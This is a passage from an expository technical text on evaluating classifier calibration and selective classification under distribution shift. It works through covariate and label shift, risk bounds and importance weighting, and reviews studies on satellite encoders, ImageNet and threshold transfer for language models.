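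Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call a change in $p(y|x)$ conditional shift. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, use "label shift" for inputs from classes that were missing in training, which is a different problem.

The unfamiliar stain doesn't fit neatly into the table because it changes $p(x)$, but we can't tell from the old data whether $p(y|x)$ stayed the same for such patches, since the old hospitals never produced one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a change as covariate shift only if every input in the new data could also have occurred in the old data.

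### Why scores change with the mix of inputs

Even the mildest kind of shift can change both scores. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to two types of patch, and is right on 95% of the first type and 65% of the second. In an even mix it is right on 80% of patches, so its calibration error is 0. At a hospital where 20% of patches are of the first type, its accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.71$ and its calibration error is 0.09, although neither the classifier nor $p(y|x)$ has changed. If the first type makes up a share $w$ of the patches, the calibration error is $0.3\,|w-0.5|$, which is 0 only when the mix is even.

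A second classifier gives the same answers but reports 0.95 for the first type and 0.65 for the second.

| Share of first type | Accuracy of both | Calibration error, always 0.8 | Calibration error, 0.95 and 0.65 | Failure AUROC, 0.95 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.62 |

The second classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on each type, so it stays calibrated under every mix. Its failure AUROC still falls from 0.73 to 0.62 when the second type becomes more common, because more of the right and wrong answers then have the same confidence. A lower failure AUROC on new data therefore doesn't show that the confidences became worse for any particular patch.

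Recalibration can't separate the first classifier's two types. Fitting it to the 20/80 mix lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.71, which reduces the error on the second type from 0.15 to 0.06 but raises it on the first from 0.15 to 0.24. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* that simple maps can worsen calibration in some regions of the input space in this way.

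### Corrupted images and naturally collected data

Evaluators can create shifted data themselves or collect it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same with CIFAR-10. Every distorted image keeps its original label, so evaluators don't need to label anything, and they can plot each score against severity for the same underlying images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the distortions and ask researchers who do it to say so. They also supply one extra distortion for each of their four categories, which evaluators could use for tuning while keeping the main 15 unseen.

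Knowing the label of a corrupted image doesn't tell us how probable that label is given the image alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. If fog covers most of a dog, the recorded label is still "dog", but people who see only the foggy picture might disagree about what it shows. At high severity, probably no classifier could recover all of the lost accuracy. The 75 versions of one photograph also aren't independent examples, so a bootstrap should resample the original photographs and keep all versions of each together.

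The main objection to artificial corruptions is that real shifts may be different. Koh and colleagues cite findings that models can be robust to corruptions but not to a change of dataset, and that one method improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Camelyon17 contains a real shift, a change of hospital, but it is less controlled than an artificial corruption because staining, scanners, patients and labelling habits may all change together. Earlier work suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets, but a drop in a score doesn't show which change caused it.

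Camelyon17 also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, the 85,054 test patches come from just 10 slides at one hospital. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole slides, and even then the interval doesn't measure how much hospitals differ. The 33,560 patches in the unshifted test set come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The shifted and unshifted test sets therefore differ in slides as well as hospital, so some of the gap between them might also appear between two groups of slides from a single hospital.

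Splits described as official aren't always the same. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tests calibration on corrupted images and on three WILDS datasets. It describes its WILDS splits as official, but it lists 78,301 test patches for Camelyon17, which doesn't match the official split. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the list of test examples.

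*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) creates graded shifts from real data by ordering each dataset by a variable that matters in practice, such as the age of concrete or the outside temperature. The first test set is a random split, the second is skewed towards one end of the variable but still overlaps the training data, and the third usually lies entirely outside the training range. The models predict quantities rather than classes, but an evaluator could build similar test sets from tissue slides by ordering them by stain intensity and holding out the darkest.

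Corruptions are better for measuring how a confidence score responds as conditions worsen, and a natural shift is better for estimating how the score will perform at a hospital. Jaeger and colleagues test confidence scores on both, because a score that works for one source of errors may fail for another.

### Inputs from classes the model never learned

A classifier with labels for 182 animal species may be given an input from a 183rd. Any label it predicts will be wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be 0. Softmax can't produce that, since with $K$ labels the largest value is at least $1/K$. An input from an unfamiliar breed of one of the 182 species still has a correct label, so the evaluator can treat it like any other input.

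Liang and colleagues put familiar and unknown-class inputs in one test set and count every accepted unknown input as an error. When Jaeger and colleagues report results on new classes, they drop the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They want to measure how well new classes are detected, and low-confidence errors on familiar inputs would obscure that.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong, and 200 images of unknown species. Liang and colleagues' approach gives 300 errors among 1,200 images, an accuracy of 75%. Jaeger and colleagues' approach leaves out the 100 misclassified familiar images, which gives 200 errors among 1,100 and an accuracy of 82%. The first approach is closer to what a user would experience, provided the share of unknown species is realistic. With 1,000 unknown images instead of 200, the accuracy under this approach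 would be 45%, and AURC and AUGRC would also change. An evaluator without a good estimate of that share should report results on the familiar images separately, along with the percentage of unknown images that the classifier rejects.

### What to freeze and what to refit

Developers usually have to choose their settings before anyone has labelled data from the new hospital. The evaluation should follow the same order:

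1. Fix the classifier. If the aim is to compare confidence scores, use the same classifier for all of them.
2. Fit the temperature on unshifted validation data, then choose the rejection threshold using the recalibrated confidences. Take this data from slides that the classifier did not train on, because it may be unusually accurate on tissue next to its training patches.
3. Compute all scores on a separate unshifted test set, to have something to compare with.
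4. Apply the same classifier, temperature and threshold to the shifted data. Report the full risk-coverage curve and the calibration error, along with the coverage and selective risk at the frozen threshold.
5. Refit the temperature and threshold on the labels of some of the shifted slides, and compute the scores again on the other slides.

The curve and the frozen threshold answer different questions. Liang and colleagues compute their curves directly on the shifted test sets and leave the choice of threshold to future work, so their results measure only what a confidence score could achieve. An invented example shows how large the difference can be:

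| Patches | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospitals | 0.90, chosen for 80% coverage | 80% | 4% |
| New hospital | 0.90, frozen | 90% | 15% |
| New hospital | 0.94, reset for 80% coverage | 80% | 11% |
| New hospital | 0.995, reset for 4% risk | 30% | 4% |

The last three rows are points on one curve. The risk at 80% coverage is 11%, but the system that the developers would have shipped makes errors on 15% of the patches it accepts and sends only half as many patches to a pathologist as planned.

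Resetting the risk requires labels, but resetting the coverage requires only the classifier's confidences. Zollo and colleagues give a bound under which the coverage measured on $n$ independent unlabelled examples is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its true value with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, that is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 for 10,000.

Refitting the temperature shows how much of the calibration error came from confidences that were too high or too low overall. In the two-type example, a temperature of about 1.55 lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.71, which removes the calibration error in the new mix but still doesn't separate the types. Separating them requires a second model that uses more than the confidence. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train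 such a model on a small labelled sample from the new population. It uses the input and signals from the original classifier to estimate the probability that the classifier is correct under the new distribution. If such a model ranks the remaining patches much better than the original confidence does, part of the ranking loss was recoverable too.

Some researchers tune on shifted data. Koh and colleagues choose their training settings on a validation set whose shift is similar to the test shift but distinct from it. This reasonably imitates a developer with data from several hospitals, but it gives the classifier more help than tuning on unshifted data, so the evaluator should say which kind was used. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, instead simulate shifts by distorting the training images, train a model to reject inputs on which the classifier's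 confidence is unreliable, and test it on other distortions. They note that the method is not guaranteed to work on kinds of shift they did not simulate.

Tuning only on unshifted data is also risky, because the method that looks best in step 3 may not be the best in step 4. Lawal and colleagues found that gains on unshifted data predicted gains under mild shift but not under severe shift, where the rank correlation was only 0.04.

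### Why a risk guarantee needs unchanged data

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a threshold with a guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that takes a target risk, an allowed probability of failure $\delta$, and $m$ labelled examples. It tries $k$ thresholds in a binary search, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up. If a threshold accepts $n$ examples and $e$ of them are wrong, its upper bound on the selective risk is the value $b$ that solves

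$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be only $\delta/k$. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ accounts for the $k$ thresholds tried. With about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a target error rate of 2% and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the procedure found a threshold that accepted 84.7% of another 5,000 images, and 1.5% of the accepted images were misclassified.

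The formula works because the number of errors among $n$ accepted examples follows a binomial distribution, with an error probability equal to the selective risk in the population the examples were drawn from. The bound therefore applies only to that population. In the two-type example, suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 patches from the even mix and finds 2,000 errors. With 99.9% confidence, the risk of accepting every patch from that mix is below about 21%, but at the hospital with the 20/80 mix the risk is 29%.

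*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same kind of binomial bound for selective classification and demonstrates it on 100 splits of ImageNet data. The images used to set the threshold come from the same source as those used to test it, so the test can confirm the mathematics but can't reveal a failure under shift.

Labels from the new hospital can restore a guarantee there, and few are needed if the threshold is frozen. The evaluator then tests only one threshold, so $k$ is 1. If the classifier makes no errors on 59 accepted patches, the selective risk is below 5% with 95% confidence. The patches must be drawn independently and at random from those the classifier accepts at the new hospital, and 59 patches from two slides would not be independent.

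### What unlabelled data can show

Suppose the new hospital has supplied patches but no labels. Under covariate shift, the evaluator can reweight the labelled patches from the old hospitals to imitate the new mix. This is importance weighting. Each old patch gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the two-type example, the weights are $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for the first type and $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for the second. The weighted error rate is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.35 = 0.29$, which equals the error rate at the new hospital. The evaluator can use the same weights in the averages used to compute selective risk and calibration error. Uneven weights reduce precision, so 1,000 patches with these weights give about the same precision as 735 unweighted ones.

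The method requires $p(y|x)$ to stay the same and every kind of new input to occur in the old data. Ulichney and Coston express the second condition as a finite limit on the weights, and note that the first can't be tested directly without labels from the new population. The old data may also contain outcomes only for patients whom doctors decided to test. Ulichney and Coston correct for this with a second set of weights, assuming that the doctors' decisions depended only on recorded information.

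The evaluator also has to know the weights, and commonly estimates them by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the new hospital uses an unfamiliar stain, this classifier will separate the two almost perfectly and give nearly every old patch a weight close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to average. Lawal and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a weighted method for prediction intervals. Under severe shift, the method gave no answer for 85% of test points because too few of the old examples had any weight.

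Under label shift, the weights instead depend on the label and equal $p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)$. The evaluator has to decide which kind of shift has occurred, and the unlabelled data may not be enough to tell. Suppose patches are either dark or pale. At the old hospitals, half the patches are tumours, 90% of tumours are dark, and 30% of normal patches are dark. The classifier classifies every dark patch as a tumour and every pale patch as normal. At the new hospital, 42% of patches are dark, compared with 60% at the old hospitals.

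| | Old hospitals | New hospital under covariate shift | New hospital under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patches | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Tumours | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Chance that a dark patch is a tumour | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Chance that a pale patch is a tumour | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 74% |

The evaluator would see the same data in both cases, so they could not determine from it whether accuracy rose to 82% or fell to 74%. If concept shift is also possible, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

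Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new $p(x)$, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the new $p(y|x)$. Measuring accuracy without labels is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier. Estimating selective risk can't be easier in general, because selective risk at full coverage is the error rate.

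Garg and colleagues still propose a practical way to estimate accuracy on shifted data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of unshifted validation examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy. Across many image and text datasets, this method's errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, which shows that many of the shifts researchers study change the classifier's confidences. But the classifier that always reports 0.8 produces the same confidences in every mix, so no method that uses only confidences could detect its drop in accuracy from 80% to 71%.

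Labelling a small sample is often easier than justifying these assumptions. With a random sample of 200 labelled patches from the new hospital, we can estimate the model's accuracy there to within about 6 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

### Separating lost accuracy from lost ranking

A worse AUGRC on shifted data doesn't show that the confidence ranks answers less well, since AUGRC depends on both accuracy and failure AUROC. The identity between them lets the evaluator separate the two. Suppose failure AUROC stays at 0.762 while accuracy falls from 90% to 60%:

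| Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC | AUGRC of a perfect ranking | AUGRC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.762 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 0.762 | 0.137 | 0.080 | 0.200 |

AUGRC is five times as high in the second row, although the ranking is equally good by failure AUROC. In both rows, AUGRC lies 48% of the way from its value under a perfect ranking to its value under a random one. A better confidence score could reduce the second value to no lower than 0.080, and any further reduction would require more accurate answers.

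If failure AUROC also fell, to 0.70, AUGRC would be 0.152, a total rise of 0.126. Changing accuracy first and failure AUROC second attributes 0.111 of that rise to accuracy and 0.015 to ranking. The opposite order attributes 0.120 to accuracy and 0.006 to ranking. The split depends on the order because a poor ranking raises AUGRC more when there are more errors to rank, so it is safer to report accuracy and failure AUROC for both datasets than a single percentage "due to ranking".

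Accuracy can fall because the classifier is unfamiliar with the new data or because the new data is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads, which are harder to detect in photographs from regions where wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained there would do worse. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone, they recommend training a second model on a mixture of old and new data and testing both models on the same new examples. Their main comparison for Camelyon17 is instead between accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals (93.2%) and accuracy at the new hospital (70.3%), so it can't separate the two causes. Training the second model requires many labelled patches from the new hospital, but an evaluator who has them can also compute that model's failure AUROC and calibration error to find out how much of the loss in each measure better training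 data could have prevented.

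## What experiments on shifted data have found

Researchers have run these evaluations on photographs, satellite images, tissue slides and exam questions, and they largely agree that calibration gets worse as the data move away from the training set. It is harder to tell whether confidence also gets worse at ranking answers, because accuracy usually falls under shift, which changes most measures of ranking.

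### Calibration under increasing distortion

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, at five levels of severity each. The methods included plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and Bayesian methods that learn a range of plausible values for a network's weights.

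The classifiers became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, kept ECE low under mild distortion but not under strong distortion, though it still did much better than plain softmax. Ensembles were the most accurate and, under strong distortion, the best calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium and strong distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage of ensembles.

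The methods ranked differently in an experiment on handwritten digits, which Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved sideways. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the least accurate on unaltered test digits but had by far the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on unaltered digits would have rejected it.

Later studies have found the same decline in calibration with newer models, and some have also measured ranking.

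### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline that applies random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features, which is how people usually deploy such models. They also examined calibration. None of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that they checked had reported a calibration metric.

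One study used four classification datasets with 10 to 45 classes and distorted the test images in three ways, each at five levels of severity. Synthetic clouds and their shadows covered between about 20% and 100% of the pixels. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur averaged each pixel with its neighbours over a width of 3 to 21 pixels.

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
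|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Almost all the encoders became overconfident, so their average confidence is roughly their accuracy plus their ECE. By this estimate, the average confidence across the 16 encoders was about 69% at cloud grade 3 and 65% at grade 5, compared with between 80% and 88% on clean images. Confidence fell, but by much less than accuracy.

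No classifier could have recovered all of the lost accuracy, as with fog in photographs. But the overconfidence could have been avoided, because a classifier can still report a confidence near its actual accuracy when the ground isn't visible.

The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the photograph encoders in all 15 combinations of distortion and grade. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when images are distorted, so the logits also change little and confidence stays high. They compared each encoder's features for clean and distorted images on a scale where 1 means that the images keep the same arrangement relative to each other. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. In all 15 combinations, encoders whose features changed less tended to have a larger increase in ECE, but the correlations were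 modest (median 0.39) and only six were statistically significant at the 5% level.

One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but made the smallest share of confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot. Lehmann and colleagues therefore treat rigidity as a hypothesis. The satellite encoders also differ from those trained on ordinary photographs in architecture, size and training recipe. For example, developers often blur and recolour ordinary photographs during training, so blur may be less of a shift for encoders trained on them.

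### Whether the best-calibrated model stays the best

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether an evaluator with only clean data can pick the model that will be best calibrated under shift. They compared the encoders' order on clean and shifted data using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of encoder pairs that keep their order minus the share that change it. It is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if half the pairs change order, and −1 if the order reverses.

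The $\tau$ between encoder rankings on clean images and under grade 3 cloud was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. Of the 120 pairs formed by the 16 encoders, about 83 kept their order by accuracy and about 64 by ECE, compared with 60 expected by chance. Accuracy on clean images predicted ECE under cloud slightly better than clean ECE did, with a $\tau$ of 0.27. Under grade 3 sensor noise, even the accuracy ranking was barely correlated with the clean one ($\tau$ was 0.05). These values are imprecise with so few encoders, but $\tau$ declined with severity for all three distortions.

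Part of the result for ECE probably comes from noise in the clean scores. Eight of the encoders have clean ECEs between 0.020 and 0.030. Three of the four test sets contain only about 1,000 images, and with 15 bins a perfectly calibrated classifier of similar accuracy could score roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on such a set by chance. The order of those eight encoders on clean images may therefore be mostly due to chance, in which case there is no reason to expect the same order on cloudy images. The orders at cloud grades 3 and 5 agreed much better with each other ($\tau$ = 0.72), so ECE can rank encoders consistently when the differences between them are large.

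ECE on clean images is little help in choosing among these encoders for use under cloud, either because their calibration changes in different ways or because the differences on clean images were too small to measure. The best choice also depended on the distortion. Swin-Tiny, a photograph encoder, had the lowest ECE at cloud grade 3 (0.09, when most of the others were above 0.2), but under motion blur of the same grade it was in the middle of the group, and ViT-L/16 was clearly better.

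Lehmann and colleagues found similar instability in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Under sensor noise, $\tau$ for the calibration ranking fell from about 0.57 at grade 1 to about 0.05 at grade 3. The ranking by segmentation accuracy deteriorated almost as much, so the calibration ranking isn't always much less stable than the accuracy ranking.

### Three attempts to repair calibration

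Lehmann and colleagues then tried to improve calibration on the four classification datasets with temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset and kept it fixed, as a developer without labelled cloudy images would have to. At cloud grade 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph encoders.

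Some individual models changed by more than these averages, in both directions. ECE fell by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and rose by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny. Temperature scaling can have either effect because it corrects the miscalibration measured on clean images. If a classifier is overconfident on those images, the fitted temperature lowers its confidence everywhere, which also helps under cloud. If it is underconfident, the temperature raises its confidence, which worsens calibration when accuracy falls. The rise for Swin-Tiny therefore suggests that it was underconfident on clean images, which may largely explain why it looked so well calibrated under cloud before scaling.

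Temperature scaling looks better by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. Averaged over the 16 encoders, it improved log loss by about 0.31 at cloud grade 5, although ECE got slightly worse. Without Prithvi, the average improvement would be less than 0.01, and log loss got worse for eight of the other 15 encoders. Log loss heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the recorded label, so one extremely overconfident model can dominate an average, and results for each model are safer to rely on here.

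Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped a little. At cloud grade 3, ensembles reduced ECE by an average of 0.024, from about 0.33, for the 15 encoders on which they tried them. The benefit was uneven, and for Prithvi the ensemble raised ECE by 0.027 at grade 5. This seems much less encouraging than the result from Ovadia and colleagues, but they trained ten complete networks. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on the features of a single encoder, so if the encoder turns a cloudy field into features typical of a lake, all five classifiers receive the same misleading input. Their experiment shows that ensembling only the classifiers isn't enough, but it doesn't test ensembles of complete networks.

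The third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which learns a distribution over functions instead of a single function. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering every confidence could alone produce this pattern, because the lowered values would be too low on easy data but closer to correct on hard data. An evaluator can test for this by comparing the method with plain softmax at a temperature chosen to give the same average confidence on clean images.

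### Whether confidence still ranks the answers

Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention. Excess AURC, averaged over encoders and datasets, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud grade 3. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as severity increased. They conclude that confidence is no longer a reliable signal for abstention under these shifts, because the classifiers make errors with high confidence.

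Abstention depends only on the order of the confidences, so high confidence in errors isn't enough to explain the smaller gain from abstaining. Both measures also depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. At 90% coverage, a classifier with accuracy $a$ can reach an accuracy of at most $a/0.9$ on the inputs it answers, so the gain can't exceed $a/9$. This limit is 9.3 percentage points at 84% accuracy, 3.8 at 34% and 1.7 at 15%. The gain would therefore have dropped a lot even with a perfect ranking.

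A negative gain is a clearer warning, because it means the rejected answers were right more often than the accepted ones. Lehmann and colleagues saw slightly negative gains for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under sensor noise. Accuracy under noise was already so low that there were few correct answers to rank above the wrong ones.

Excess AURC needs a similar correction. Dividing the reported value by that of a random ranking, $-a\ln a$, gives an approximate normalised AURC.

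| Test images | Mean accuracy | Reported excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 0.42 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

(The ratios are rough because they use the accuracy averaged over encoders and datasets. Averaging the random value over the separate accuracies would give a smaller number, so the ratios are somewhat too low.)

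If the ratio had stayed at 0.26, excess AURC would still have risen to 0.095 at cloud grade 3. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for a little under two fifths of the reported increase, and the rest reflects worse ranking. Ranking deteriorates further between grades 3 and 5, where the ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.71, but excess AURC barely changes, from 0.187 to 0.201. On average, confidence probably still ranked answers better than chance under full cloud, but not by much.

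### An apparent disagreement with results on ImageNet

Cattelan and Silva reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tuned their rescaled-logit confidence on 5,000 clean ImageNet images and kept the softmax confidence where rescaling brought no clear improvement. They then tested all 84 of their classifiers on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. They also tested six of the classifiers on the distorted images of ImageNet-C.

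Normalised AURC was worse on ImageNetV2 for every classifier, but the clean and ImageNetV2 values had a correlation of 0.983. It was also strongly related to accuracy, both on ImageNetV2 and for the six classifiers on ImageNet-C. Cattelan and Silva conclude that selective classification is robust to shift in the sense that it gets no worse than expected from the drop in accuracy.

In their results, for example, one ResNet-50 network was 80.8% accurate on clean images. The table shows how many shifted images it could accept while keeping that accuracy. The last column shows the most it could accept with a perfect ranking.

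| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage, softmax | Coverage, rescaled logits | Coverage, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

Abstention is still useful at level 2, where the network can return to its original accuracy of 80.8% by abstaining on about 41% of the images. However, this requires choosing the threshold on the shifted data, and a threshold fixed beforehand might not maintain that accuracy.

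The two studies' numbers don't conflict, although the studies seem to disagree about whether confidence remains useful under shift. In both, confidence ranks answers less well as accuracy falls, even after normalising. Cattelan and Silva claim that ranking quality has the same relationship with accuracy on shifted data as on clean data. To contradict this, Lehmann and colleagues would have to show that a classifier with 34% accuracy under cloud ranks its answers worse than one with 34% accuracy on clean images, but they didn't make that comparison.

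The way excess AURC varies with accuracy could explain one of their results that looks like evidence against Cattelan and Silva. On clean images, more accurate encoders tended to have a lower excess AURC ($\tau$ was about 0.73). Under cloud and sensor noise, this relationship disappeared and in some cases reversed, with $\tau$ as low as −0.53. The excess AURC of a random ranking is highest at an accuracy of about 37%. Below 37%, if two encoders rank their answers equally well by normalised AURC, the more accurate one has the higher excess AURC. A reversal is therefore expected when most encoders are below 37%, even if the more accurate ones still tend to rank their answers better.

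The studies also used different confidence scores. Lehmann and colleagues used plain softmax. In the table above, rescaling the logits increased coverage by about six percentage points over softmax under moderate distortion. Rescaling might also help the satellite encoders, but nobody has shown this. Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers whose ranking improved most tended to be underconfident on clean images, whereas most of the satellite encoders were overconfident under shift.

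A strong relationship between accuracy and ranking also doesn't show that lower accuracy causes worse ranking. In the earlier example with two types of patch, a change in the mix lowered both accuracy and failure AUROC, but neither drop caused the other. An evaluator can still use the relationship to predict how bad the ranking will be at a new hospital, but increasing accuracy by a particular method won't necessarily improve the ranking.

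Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classification on CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17. Selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C became more severe, and also at the new hospital in Camelyon17. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and recommend combining it with shift detection.

Averaged over all coverages, this shortfall is the excess AURC, so it depends on accuracy in the same way. With the accuracies that Koh and colleagues reported for Camelyon17, the excess AURC of a random ranking would rise from 0.066 to 0.248. The shortfall could therefore nearly quadruple without any change in normalised AURC. Rabanser and Papernot's curves show that users lose a lot from shift, which matters whatever the cause. But the curves don't separate worse ranking from lower accuracy, so a developer can't tell from them whether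 a better confidence score would help.

### Transferring thresholds between sets of questions

People who deploy language models often choose a confidence threshold on one set of questions and then use it on another. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested how this affects the error rate of three fairly small models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the experiments used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with confidence measured as the probability of the chosen option.

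Salem and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the questions so that a 95% confidence upper bound on the error rate among answered questions stayed below 10%. They then measured the error rate on the other half and repeated the split 500 times. Even without a shift, Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits, against a target of 5%. They attribute this to the small number of questions used for calibration. It is probably also due to chance variation in the error rate measured on a few hundred test questions, and to trying 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. The baseline for the shifted results is therefore 11%.

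Salem and colleagues sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence. They set the threshold on an equal mix, then tested it on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy questions. Qwen's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, and its error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of the splits, compared with 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma.

Defining difficulty by the same confidence that sets the threshold could make this failure look worse than it is. When the test was repeated with difficulty defined by another model's confidence, the limit was still exceeded in 31% of the splits for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group reduced these figures to between 2% and 7%. Such thresholds remain valid when the mix of groups changes, but not when the questions within a group change.

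**From one question set to another.** A threshold chosen on harder questions can also be too strict for easier ones. MMLU-Pro is harder than ARC and has ten options per question. With thresholds chosen on MMLU-Pro, Llama answered 29% of the ARC questions, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. With a threshold chosen on ARC itself, Llama answered 70%. Small models probably make so many mistakes on MMLU-Pro that almost no threshold meets the 10% error limit there, which leaves no useful threshold to apply to ARC.

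Importance weighting of the MMLU-Pro questions raised Llama's coverage only to 38%. New labels worked much better:

| Labelled ARC questions | Llama's coverage with a threshold from these alone | Coverage when pooled with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because a 10% error limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered questions without an error. Pooling the old and new questions helps when there are very few new labels, but makes the results worse when there are 100 or more.

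Salem and colleagues also tried to transfer thresholds from one set of open-ended questions, Natural Questions, to another, TriviaQA. The models answered nothing on TriviaQA, and they also answered nothing when the threshold came from up to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions alone. The paper attributes the first result to the two sets being too different for transfer. But the second result involved no transfer, so the problem must lie at least partly in the models' accuracy or confidence on TriviaQA itself.

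The largest increase in errors came from changing the instructions while keeping the questions the same. Under the default prompt, Qwen answered 87% of the ARC questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. With the same threshold and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it answered 67% and got 20.3% of those wrong. A more formally worded prompt made little difference: Qwen answered 90% and got 7.8% of those wrong.

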